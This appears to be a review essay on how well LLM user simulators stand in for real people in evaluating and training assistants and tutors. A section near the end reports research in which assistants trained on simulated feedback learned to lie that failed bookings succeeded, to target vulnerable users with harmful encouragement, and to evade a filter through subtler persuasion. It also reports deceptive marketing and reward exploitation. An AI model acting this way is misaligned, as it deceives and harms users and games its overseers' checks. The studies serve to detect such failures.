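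The simulators were generally wordier, more polite and more forthcoming than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. In one task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

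The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". One possible cause is that simulated users volunteer information that the agent should have to work out. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this by comparing the odds that a piece of information came from the user in simulated and real conversations. If simulated users supply 60% of the information and real users supply 40%, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and their ratio is 2.25.

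A high score on the index doesn't guarantee accurate results about an agent, and a low style score doesn't rule them out. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, not far above the 8.1 points between groups of people. The behavior scores also compare averages, so they can miss a lack of variety. If half of real customers thank the agent in every turn and the other half never do, a simulator whose customers all thank the agent in half their turns would get full marks.

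Simulators were worse at the second job, rating the agent. GPT-5.1 and people filled in the same survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more humanlike than people did, by more than half the length of the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely to rate the task as complete.

The automatic success check could not replace people's ratings either. People rated 70.6% of the exchanges it failed as successful, and a third of those it passed as failed or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. Some of its results may be wrong, since other researchers have found faults in this version of τ-bench. But people's ratings can be wrong too, because a customer can be satisfied with an exchange that the agent recorded incorrectly.

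### Which way the error runs

Simulated customers were easier on average than real ones in both studies, by about 5 points in Seshadri and colleagues' and by up to 14 in Zhou and colleagues'. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks, which seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that it makes agents look too good. But Seshadri and colleagues classed tasks as hard when GPT-4o's own simulated runs failed, so bad luck in those runs could make a task count as hard. Zhou and colleagues classed tasks by the average success over all their simulators, so bad luck with one simulator had little influence.

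The studies also used different agents and treated their participants differently. Zhou and colleagues had a model screen the human conversations and kept only those in which people played their part well. This probably raised the human success rate, so the gap between simulated users and ordinary customers could be larger. But participants in both studies were acting out made-up errands. People with their own money at stake might take more care, which would narrow the gap.

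Not every simulator is too easy, as the agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism, and the simulators' low index scores support that explanation.

### A simulated twin for each person

Many questions about assistants can be checked only against people's preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of 530 people from 52 countries with those of their simulated twins. The same people had rated chatbots' replies for a public dataset two years earlier. In the new study, each person talked to four versions of Llama side by side on four topics and ranked them for each topic. The first version was the standard model, the second was fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, the third was fine-tuned to adapt to each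 person's own ratings, and the fourth received a description of the person in its prompt.

Each twin was GPT-4o prompted with the person's demographics, values and wishes for how AI should behave. In one condition, the twin read the person's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it first held its own conversations on the same topic.

Across all the trials, the twins' rankings gave the four models nearly the same relative standing as people's did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. With only four models, however, a high correlation is easy to get. Length may explain much of the agreement, since people and twins favored longer replies to a similar degree. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the standard one and 355 for the two fine-tuned ones. People ranked the models in the same order, from worst to best, so ranking them by length alone would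 have given the same result except for the small difference between the two fine-tuned models.

The twins were much less accurate about individuals. The last column of the table shows the approximate share of model pairs that the two rankings order the same way, calculated from the correlations that Kirk and colleagues report.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favorite | Pairs in the same order |
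|---|---|---|
| The person's own scores | 68.8% | 79% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Random ranking | 25.0% | 50% |

Errors about individuals can cancel out when researchers average over more than 1,800 rankings. Here even a severe bias toward the model listed first cancelled out, because the researchers had shuffled the order. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model on the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, compared with 24.1% and 28.6% for people. A developer who always listed the new model first would have greatly overrated it.

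On ten-point scales, GPT-5.4 rated the twins as more flattering and agreeable towards the assistant than people were (3.4 versus 1.2), and their writing as less natural (2.3 versus 7.3). The twins chose general policy topics such as remote work, while people also raised abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The assistant tended to become more flattering in its next turn after a person did, but slightly less flattering after a twin did. A simulation could therefore miss flattery that escalates between the assistant and real users.

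### Relying on an answer

Preferences and completed purchases don't show whether a simulated user would be misled as a person would. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It uses the published results of Rel-A.I., an experiment in which 50 people saw a question and the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", then chose whether to use the hidden answer or look it up themselves. For college maths, they relied on the AI 90.1% of the time after confident wording, 58.5% after moderately confident wording and 14.6% after unsure wording.

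Wang and Hu gave the same choice to seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Mistral Small matched people most closely, but it was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for always predicting people's overall average. It relied on confident answers more often than unsure ones by about 32 points, compared with 77 for people. Some smaller models hardly responded to the wording. One looked up every answer, and another relied on 83% of the maths answers even when the AI sounded unsure.

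A simulator that is less swayed by confident wording than people are would understate the harm an overconfident assistant does. Wang and Hu tested none of the leading commercial models, which might do better. They also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question because the original experiment's detailed records are not public.

### Pushing back

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested how well newer models simulate users' reactions to disagreement. Huang took 1,821 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a language model then judged whether each message, real or simulated, disputed what the assistant had said. The Claude models wrote messages for only 200 of the conversations.

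| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (main simulator) | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them as when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back equally often either way. Its pushback depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed what the user said, Luna disputed 16% of the endorsements that a model judged correct and 58% of those judged incorrect, compared with 7% and 12% for real users. For example, one user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never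 sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was wrong.

The other simulators responded more to disagreement, but Sol, Sonnet and Opus pushed back far too often overall. A simulator can therefore match how often people push back without matching what prompts them to, or the reverse.

The size of Luna's error is uncertain. After a challenge, Luna often replied that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), which the judge didn't count as pushback. About half of these replies seemed to be insistence presented as clarification. Counting those as pushback would shrink the 12-point difference between Luna and real users to between 5 and 8 points. The study also relied on language models to label the conversations, the replies and the correctness of the assistant's position, with no new human labels. It covers only unusually clear challenges,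 because in a random sample real users pushed back 8% to 10% of the time.

A simulated user like Luna is a poor test of an assistant that might mislead people, because the simulated user draws on its own knowledge to catch mistakes that the real user would let pass. This is similar to the simulators that classified texts themselves instead of using the explanations.

### Instructions to act more human

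The easiest remedy is a better prompt, but fixing one behavior often makes another worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and its index score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulator a typical name and a city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. Wang and Hu's personas cut one model's average error from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased its errors about differences between subjects.

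Huang tried two remedies for Luna. Examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's, but it still pushed back about equally after challenges and endorsements. An instruction to use only the knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, produced a realistic difference between those two rates. Luna also corrected its own character less often, but it still disputed 52% of the challenges that it could probably identify as wrong, down from 54%. It may have followed only the part of the instruction about agreement.

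### Profiles and training from real conversations

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced invented personas with 7,275 profiles of WildChat users. For each user, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with examples from the user's own messages. The examples show how strongly to apply each command, because models tend to exaggerate instructions that come without examples. When told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 added stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset.

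To test the profiles, the researchers simulated 600 real conversations, removing any examples that came from the conversation under test. A GPT-4o judge compared each simulated user with the original on five qualities. Using profiles raised the share of matches from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four qualities, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%, so the simulated users still differed from the originals about two-thirds of the time.

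GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played the user and the assistant, and judged the results, so the test could miss faults that GPT-4o doesn't detect. Automatic judges of fidelity can agree with people. For *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the researchers labelled 100 pairs of simulations by hand and agreed with a different judge, GPT-5.4 mini, 80.5% of the time when its scores for the two simulations differed by one point and 97.4% when they differed by three or more. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their judge with people in their main results.

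On τ-bench, adding the profiles lowered the agent's success by just over 3 points on average. Zhu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of a more realistic test, but a lower score alone doesn't show realism, as the fine-tuned simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study illustrate. Zhu and colleagues assigned profiles to tasks at random, and a terse profile sometimes made the simulator leave out essential details. In one case, it didn't say which two reservations to cancel, and the agent cancelled four. A real customer who writes tersely might still have named the two.

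A good simulator should also react sensibly to an assistant unlike those in its data. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing this. Paid participants shopped for clothes and were unknowingly assigned either a helpful AI assistant or one that the researchers had designed to misinterpret requests and search badly. The dataset has more than 4,000 conversations, and participants reported their satisfaction and frustration at each turn.

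*ConvApparel*, a summary on Google's research site (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), describes a comparison of a prompted simulator, one given similar human conversations as examples, and one fine-tuned on human conversations. In the key test, the second and third drew only on conversations with the good assistant, then talked to the bad one. Both became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had, while the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient. Yet a classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones still identified nearly all the simulated ones, partly by their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking. The researchers don't know how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant.

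### Training to pass as the user

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, made passing as human the goal of training. Their simulator, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3, reads a person's earlier messages and writes that person's next reply. A much larger model compares this reply with the real one and gives a score s from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the simulated reply looks much more like the real person's. The reward is

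(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6,

so a score above 5 earns nothing extra. The researchers added this limit because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to exploit the judge. A reply that looks much more human than the human's own is a sign of over-optimisation.

Next, 360 people tried to pick the real user's reply from pairs of one real and one simulated reply. A perfect imitation would fool people half the time. When the simulator had been fine-tuned on real replies alone, people picked its reply 49% of the time in chatbot conversations and 41% on Reddit. After it was trained with the reward, those figures were 57% and 50%.

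The Reddit result is a clear improvement. In the chatbot conversations, the fine-tuned simulator was already about as hard to tell from the user as possible, and further training made people choose its replies over the real ones. This suggests that it learned to match an idea of how users write, and that the limit on the reward did not fully prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually better than people at spotting the real reply, so the simulated replies still had clues that people missed. Participants judged one reply at a time, so the test doesn't show whether a simulator that sounds like a particular person would also make that person's decisions.

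## Assistants trained on simulated users

A developer who wants a better assistant cares more about what the assistant learns from a simulated user than about how human that user sounds. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judged simulators by what assistants learned from them in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant on different simulated users, then had people talk to the trained assistants.

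In this kind of training, every conversation has a goal that the assistant isn't told. Suh and colleagues got these goals by having a language model summarise what real users wanted in WildChat conversations. The simulator receives one goal and writes the user's messages. After at most five exchanges, two judge models that know the goal read the whole conversation and score the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. For each goal, the RL algorithm compares the rewards from five conversations.

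Scoring whole conversations lets training reward the assistant for asking questions. If someone wants help with a letter, a judge that scored each reply separately would tend to favor a draft over a question about who will read the letter, because the draft looks more helpful. But the question may lead to a better letter two turns later.

### Four simulated users

Every run used the same starting assistant (a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters), judges and training algorithm. All four simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model, and three of them role-played users. The first wrote every message from a prompt describing a user who makes little effort and occasional mistakes. The second began with a real user's opening message and role-played from there. The third also continued from a real opening message, but with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless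 typist. The fourth was fine-tuned on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations and also began with a real opening message.

In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants, which answered side by side. For at least five turns, participants chose the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The three assistants tested were the untrained one, the one trained on the fully role-played user and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator.

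Training on the role-played user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the role-play-trained one. Participants often found its writing more personal and context-aware, though sometimes too long. They liked the role-play-trained assistant's thoroughness but often called it stiff and heavy with bullet points.

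These choices record approval. Nobody assessed the finished documents, so the study doesn't show that anyone wrote a better blog post.

The researchers tested all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real users. Each task has a checklist of about 11 requirements. Three models that had not served as judges in training voted on which requirements each reply met.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant |
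|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing after a real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Personas added about one percentage point, which could be chance. The real opening message added three of the eight points between the fully role-played user and the fine-tuned one. The human test compared only those two users, so it can't separate the benefit of realistic follow-up messages from that of realistic openings.

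The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the fully role-played one was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not significant in maths or in coding and debugging. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, not on how it deals with the user. Their participants did only writing tasks, where the simulator seems to matter most, so the preference might have been smaller across a wider range of tasks.

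The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, by giving it the beginnings of real conversations from WildChat and rewarding only its next reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, more than any assistant trained on role-playing and about as many as the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests a single reply to an existing conversation. In full conversations with five different simulators, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than the one trained without a simulator, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, a modest gain for the extra work of simulation.

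### Larger simulators and a follow-up

Using a larger model for the simulated user helped more when the simulator was fine-tuned than when it role-played a persona. Replacing the persona simulator's 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the share of requirements that assistants met from 57.7% to 59.2%, which was not a significant improvement. Assistants trained on fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, and the largest simulator's lead over the other two was significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely.

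A later experiment found a much smaller difference between assistants trained on the two kinds of simulator. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant on 4-billion-parameter simulators that all started from real opening messages. The assistant met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements before training, 39.8% after training on a role-playing simulator and 40.6% after training on a fine-tuned one. That gap of 0.8 points compares with 5.1 points when Suh and colleagues trained an assistant of the same size. The later experiment used smaller simulators, a different judge and a reward for every turn, any of which might explain the smaller gap. It included no human test of the assistants.

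Naous and colleagues also trained a simulator to rate the assistant from 1 to 5 before writing each message, which removed the need for a separate judge and more than halved the computation. The assistant trained on those ratings met 41.4% of the requirements. The simulator learned to rate from Gemini 3.1 Pro's guesses about what WildChat users had thought, so its ratings are a proxy based on another proxy. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the simulator's ratings correlated with people's at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size.

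### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Testing every design with people would be expensive, so Suh and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They paired each assistant with simulators it had not trained on. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT, that had not been used to train any of the assistants. The table shows the average judge scores out of 100 for four of the assistants.

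| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained on role-playing throughout | Trained on role-playing with personas | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing throughout | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the fully role-played user, the assistant trained on that simulator and the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator look equally good. When tested with either fine-tuned simulator, they score about ten points apart, and people preferred the assistant that scored higher. A developer who tested only with the role-played simulator used in training would have missed the difference.

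But the test reproduced only part of the human result. With both fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained on the role-played user still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people had no preference between them. An unfamiliar simulator can help a developer choose between two trained assistants, but a developer relying on it here would have wrongly concluded that both were better than the untrained one.

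### Narrow practice and flawed judges

Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to how predictable role-played users are. Given the same reply, a role-playing model tends to respond in much the same way each time, while real users are less consistent and less cooperative. One WildChat user asked for a website as a PDF, received instructions for converting it, and replied "Can you do that for me?" An assistant that trains with predictable users gets very little practice outside a small set of conversations. If the assistant then gives a real person a clumsy reply, the person can respond with a message unlike any the assistant has seen, which makes its next reply worse.

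The scores support this account. When the researchers tested assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-playing after a real opening fell further behind as the conversation went on. When they tested with the role-playing simulator, the gap stayed about the same.

Some kinds of realism seem to matter more than others. Simulators generally produced better assistants when their messages were closer to real ones in meaning and length, and when they ended conversations at more realistic points. Matching people's average word length or capitalisation did not generally lead to better assistants. A realism score that weighted all these features equally could therefore rank a simulator above another that produces better assistants.

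Training on too narrow a range of simulated users and training with a flawed judge are different problems that need different fixes. If every simulated user promptly answers the assistant's questions, the assistant may deserve its high scores in those conversations and still respond badly when a person ignores a question. More varied users would help. If the judge overrates bullet points, the assistant will score too high for using them whoever the user is. A more realistic simulator won't fix that, but a better judge might.

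A developer can separate the simulator's effects from the judge's by changing each while keeping the other fixed. Suh and colleagues used the same judges in every training run, so a flaw in the judges can't by itself explain why people preferred one trained assistant to the other. Such a flaw might explain the 12-point gain that people didn't notice, because the tests with unfamiliar simulators used the training judges' scoring.

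An assistant can also become too closely fitted to a simulator's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained with a simulated user at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The agent trained with the nearly deterministic user earned more reward in training, but its performance fell when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user. The agent trained with the more varied user earned less in training, but its performance held steady or improved with GPT-4.1. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) had already warned that a system fitted too closely to one simulator may do badly with another simulator or with people.

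Random word choice is probably not enough on its own. Suh and colleagues ran all their simulators at the same fairly high temperature, and the role-played users still trained worse assistants. Fine-tuned simulators, like other proxies, can become less reliable as training changes the assistant's replies, so Suh and colleagues suggest occasionally collecting new human conversations with the current assistant. To decide where new data would help most, Dann and colleagues train a separate policy that earns reward wherever the simulator is wrong. This reduced the error in the situations that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in simple control tasks, but they did not test it on conversation.

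### Role-played users that did help

Training with role-played users has also produced an assistant that people liked better. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had GPT-4o mini play users with hidden goals while training Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on document editing, coding and maths. To score a reply, they simulated the next few turns of the conversation and averaged the results of

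R = task score − min(λ · length, 1) + interactivity.

For document editing, the task score measures how closely the final text matches a real article, which served as the user's goal. The length counts the tokens the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for them, and a judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. In one coding example, a user requested a function to split a text file into words. The original model's answer relied on the assumption that the user also wanted to delete common words, while the trained model generated questions about such choices before any code. A reward for the immediate reply favored the original model's answer, but a reward that took in the next two or three turns favored the trained model's.

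In the human test, 201 people wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, or the trained model. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%. People also finished 10.4% sooner with it than with the original model, and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. About 57% of its users rated their document very good, compared with 39% for the original model. The time saved is evidence of a practical benefit, but only the writers themselves rated the documents.

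This seems to conflict with the null result from Suh and colleagues, who copied their role-playing prompt and their judges' scoring instructions from *CollabLLM*. But Suh and colleagues used only the instructions for scoring helpfulness, while Wu and colleagues also rewarded interactivity and closeness to a real article, and penalised length. Much of Wu and colleagues' gain may have come from that reward, regardless of who played the user. In simulated document editing, one version of their trained model scored 92% for interactivity, compared with 62% for the prompted model, but its similarity to the target article was only slightly higher, at 36.8% compared with 35.0%. Training had mainly made the model more interactive, and a simulated user doesn't need to be very realistic to teach an assistant to ask questions.

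Differences in how the tests were run probably matter too. Each participant in *CollabLLM* stayed with one assistant, so a question it asked early could help later in the conversation. Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, which puts a question at a disadvantage against a finished draft. The conversation then continued from the preferred reply, so neither assistant controlled its course. An assistant that helps mainly by steering the whole conversation would have had little chance to show that benefit.

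The training tasks also differed. *CollabLLM* trained its assistant on document editing, which is close to what its participants did, while Suh and colleagues trained on general chat and tested on writing. The two studies also used different models for the assistant and the simulator. No one has tested these explanations separately. A direct test would train the same assistant model with the *CollabLLM* reward, once on role-played users and once on fine-tuned users, and give each participant a single assistant for the whole task.

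### Users who reward manipulation

In these experiments, a separate judge supplied the reward. Using the simulated user's own approval as the reward creates a different risk. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model behaved harmfully in all four. When a booking failed, for instance, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error gave worse ratings.

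In the therapy setting, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that these users gave positive ratings to replies encouraging harmful behavior such as drug use. The other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful behavior, while advising everyone else properly. The descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed that clue and left other differences.

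Some invented numbers show why so few users are enough. Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 20% of the time, and gameable users do the reverse. An assistant that gives everyone good advice earns

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8%.

An assistant that encourages only the gameable 2% of users scores 80%, the highest possible score, compared with 21.2% if it encourages everyone. As long as it can tell the groups apart, ordinary users' ratings do nothing to discourage this behavior. The score is only 1.2 points higher than if it encouraged no one, so a developer watching the average rating would hardly notice.

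Two attempts to prevent this had limited success and sometimes backfired. The researchers mixed in standard safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting this hardly reduced the harmful behavior, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, a subtler behavior that got past the filter and still earned good ratings.

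Standard tests missed much of the problem even without these measures. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were gameable, they were no different from the original model's. A benchmark won't trigger the misbehavior if its questions contain none of the cues that identify a gameable user.

Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward manipulation, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. It does show that if such users exist and the assistant can identify them, ordinary training can lead it to single them out for manipulation, even if nobody intends that. The researchers consider their simulated feedback plausible for at least some minorities of users, though they call the setting about risky choices unrealistic. They did not train on real users because of the cost and the ethical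 problems.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found similar side effects when models competed for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social-media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Simulated audiences also determined the sales and engagement figures, so the experiment doesn't show that the same messages would win over people.

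### Real users' reactions

The closest test with real users comes from Meta, where Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies users would give a heart, or "Love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they describe then training Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) using this prediction as a reward, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

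Before the experiment, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. The researchers then randomly assigned users to a baseline model or to one of two models trained on the reward model's prediction, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the baseline, giving the prediction a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28%. Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so the larger gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

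Gains in predicted approval carried over to real approval here, but the more heavily trained model also learned to say goodbye too early, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated its farewells turn after turn. Both trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

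Han and colleagues did not look for the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found, and an average over a million prompts could easily hide it. The increase in hearts was largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be vulnerable. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. The experiment measured whether people reacted warmly, but not whether those who asked for relationship support received good advice.

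## Tutors trained on simulated students

A tutor succeeds if students can do more afterwards, and measuring that takes far longer than measuring a user's reaction to a reply. Researchers therefore tested teaching methods on simulated students long before language models existed. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traces one early approach to 1982 work that treated students' errors as bugs in a procedure. Programs of this kind need many handwritten rules.

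Statistical models need fewer. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s, estimates the probability that a student has mastered a skill. It uses four numbers: the chance that the student knows the skill at the start, learns it from a practice problem, slips despite knowing it, or guesses correctly without knowing it. Suppose the chance of mastery is 40%, and the chances of a slip, a lucky guess and learning are 10%, 20% and 10%. After a correct answer, the chance that the student already knew the skill is

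(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%,

and the chance of having learned it from the problem raises this to 77.5%. Two more correct answers bring the estimate to about 99%.

A developer can use such a model to find a teaching policy (a rule for choosing the next problem) and then to predict how much students will learn under it. But the standard model assumes that students never forget a skill they have mastered, so the best policy under it never schedules revision. Students simulated with the same model never need revision, so the policy will appear to work very well when tested on them.

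Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, report a real case of a misleading prediction. The student model behind an adaptive policy for a fractions tutor predicted a large advantage over a standard policy, but real students did not learn significantly more with it. The researchers proposed testing every policy under several student models, including ones that played no part in designing it. The results form a matrix, as in this example with invented test scores:

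| Student model used for the test | Fixed order | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting (used to design A) | 60 | 80 | 68 |
| Forgetting | 55 | 50 | 62 |
| Later skills depend on earlier ones | 58 | 57 | 65 |

Policy A easily beats the fixed order under its own model but loses to it under the other two. Policy B beats the fixed order under all three, so it is the better one to try in a classroom. This is like testing an assistant with simulated users it has not trained on, and it has the same weakness, since the matrix can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

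### The competence paradox

Knowledge tracing can't take in a tutor's explanation. A language model can read one and reply to it, but it usually knows the subject already. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox: developers ask a broadly capable model to behave like someone with partial knowledge, but the model can't unlearn what it knows. Qwen had the same problem in Shu and colleagues' experiment, where it stood in for the readers and was right far too often.

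In their account, a valid simulated student applies a misconception wherever it is relevant and keeps it through a conversation until teaching changes it. On everything else, the student performs at its assumed level, without using an expert's shortcuts or making random mistakes.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether misconceptions give way only to relevant teaching. Seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, played a student who had given a wrong answer that results from a known misconception. The teacher's feedback then took one of three forms. Relevant feedback addressed that misconception, irrelevant feedback addressed a different one from the same area of maths, and generic feedback was "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" If F is the share of simulated students who then gave the right answer,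 the selectivity score is

F(relevant) − ½ · [F(irrelevant) + F(generic)].

A student who always corrects the mistake after relevant feedback and never otherwise scores 1. One who reacts in the same way to all feedback scores 0. These are some of the results on a set of school maths problems:

| Model playing the student | Relevant | Irrelevant | Generic | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
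| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 80 billion, reasoning version | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either of two problem sets, even when prompted to consider whether the feedback fitted its approach to the problem. The models that solved the most problems after generic feedback were the least selective.

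The researchers gave the models their character's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the models had to infer it. That can't fully explain the failure, because in another version the models first explained their wrong answers, and several of the stronger ones gave explanations that fitted the misconception well but still dropped it as soon as they got any feedback.

The study did not test real students, so their score is unknown. It is probably below 1, because some students who hear "try again" will find a careless slip on their own.

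### A hint that shouldn't have worked

One problem was to solve |x + 1| = −14 for x. The simulated student had answered 13, apparently by ignoring the minus sign. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value can't be negative, and the relevant feedback pointed this out. The irrelevant feedback warned against a different mistake, taking the absolute value of x first and then dealing with the 1 separately. Although the irrelevant feedback didn't mention negative numbers, the reasoning version of Qwen3 replied to it that it had "totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative" and concluded that there was no solution.

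Suppose a tutor trains on this simulator and earns one point whenever the student's next answer is right. At the rates in the table, a tutor that diagnoses the misconception correctly averages 0.96 points, while one that picks the wrong misconception or only says "try again" averages 0.95. Correct diagnosis adds only 0.01 points, so even a slight penalty for length would train the tutor to stop explaining.

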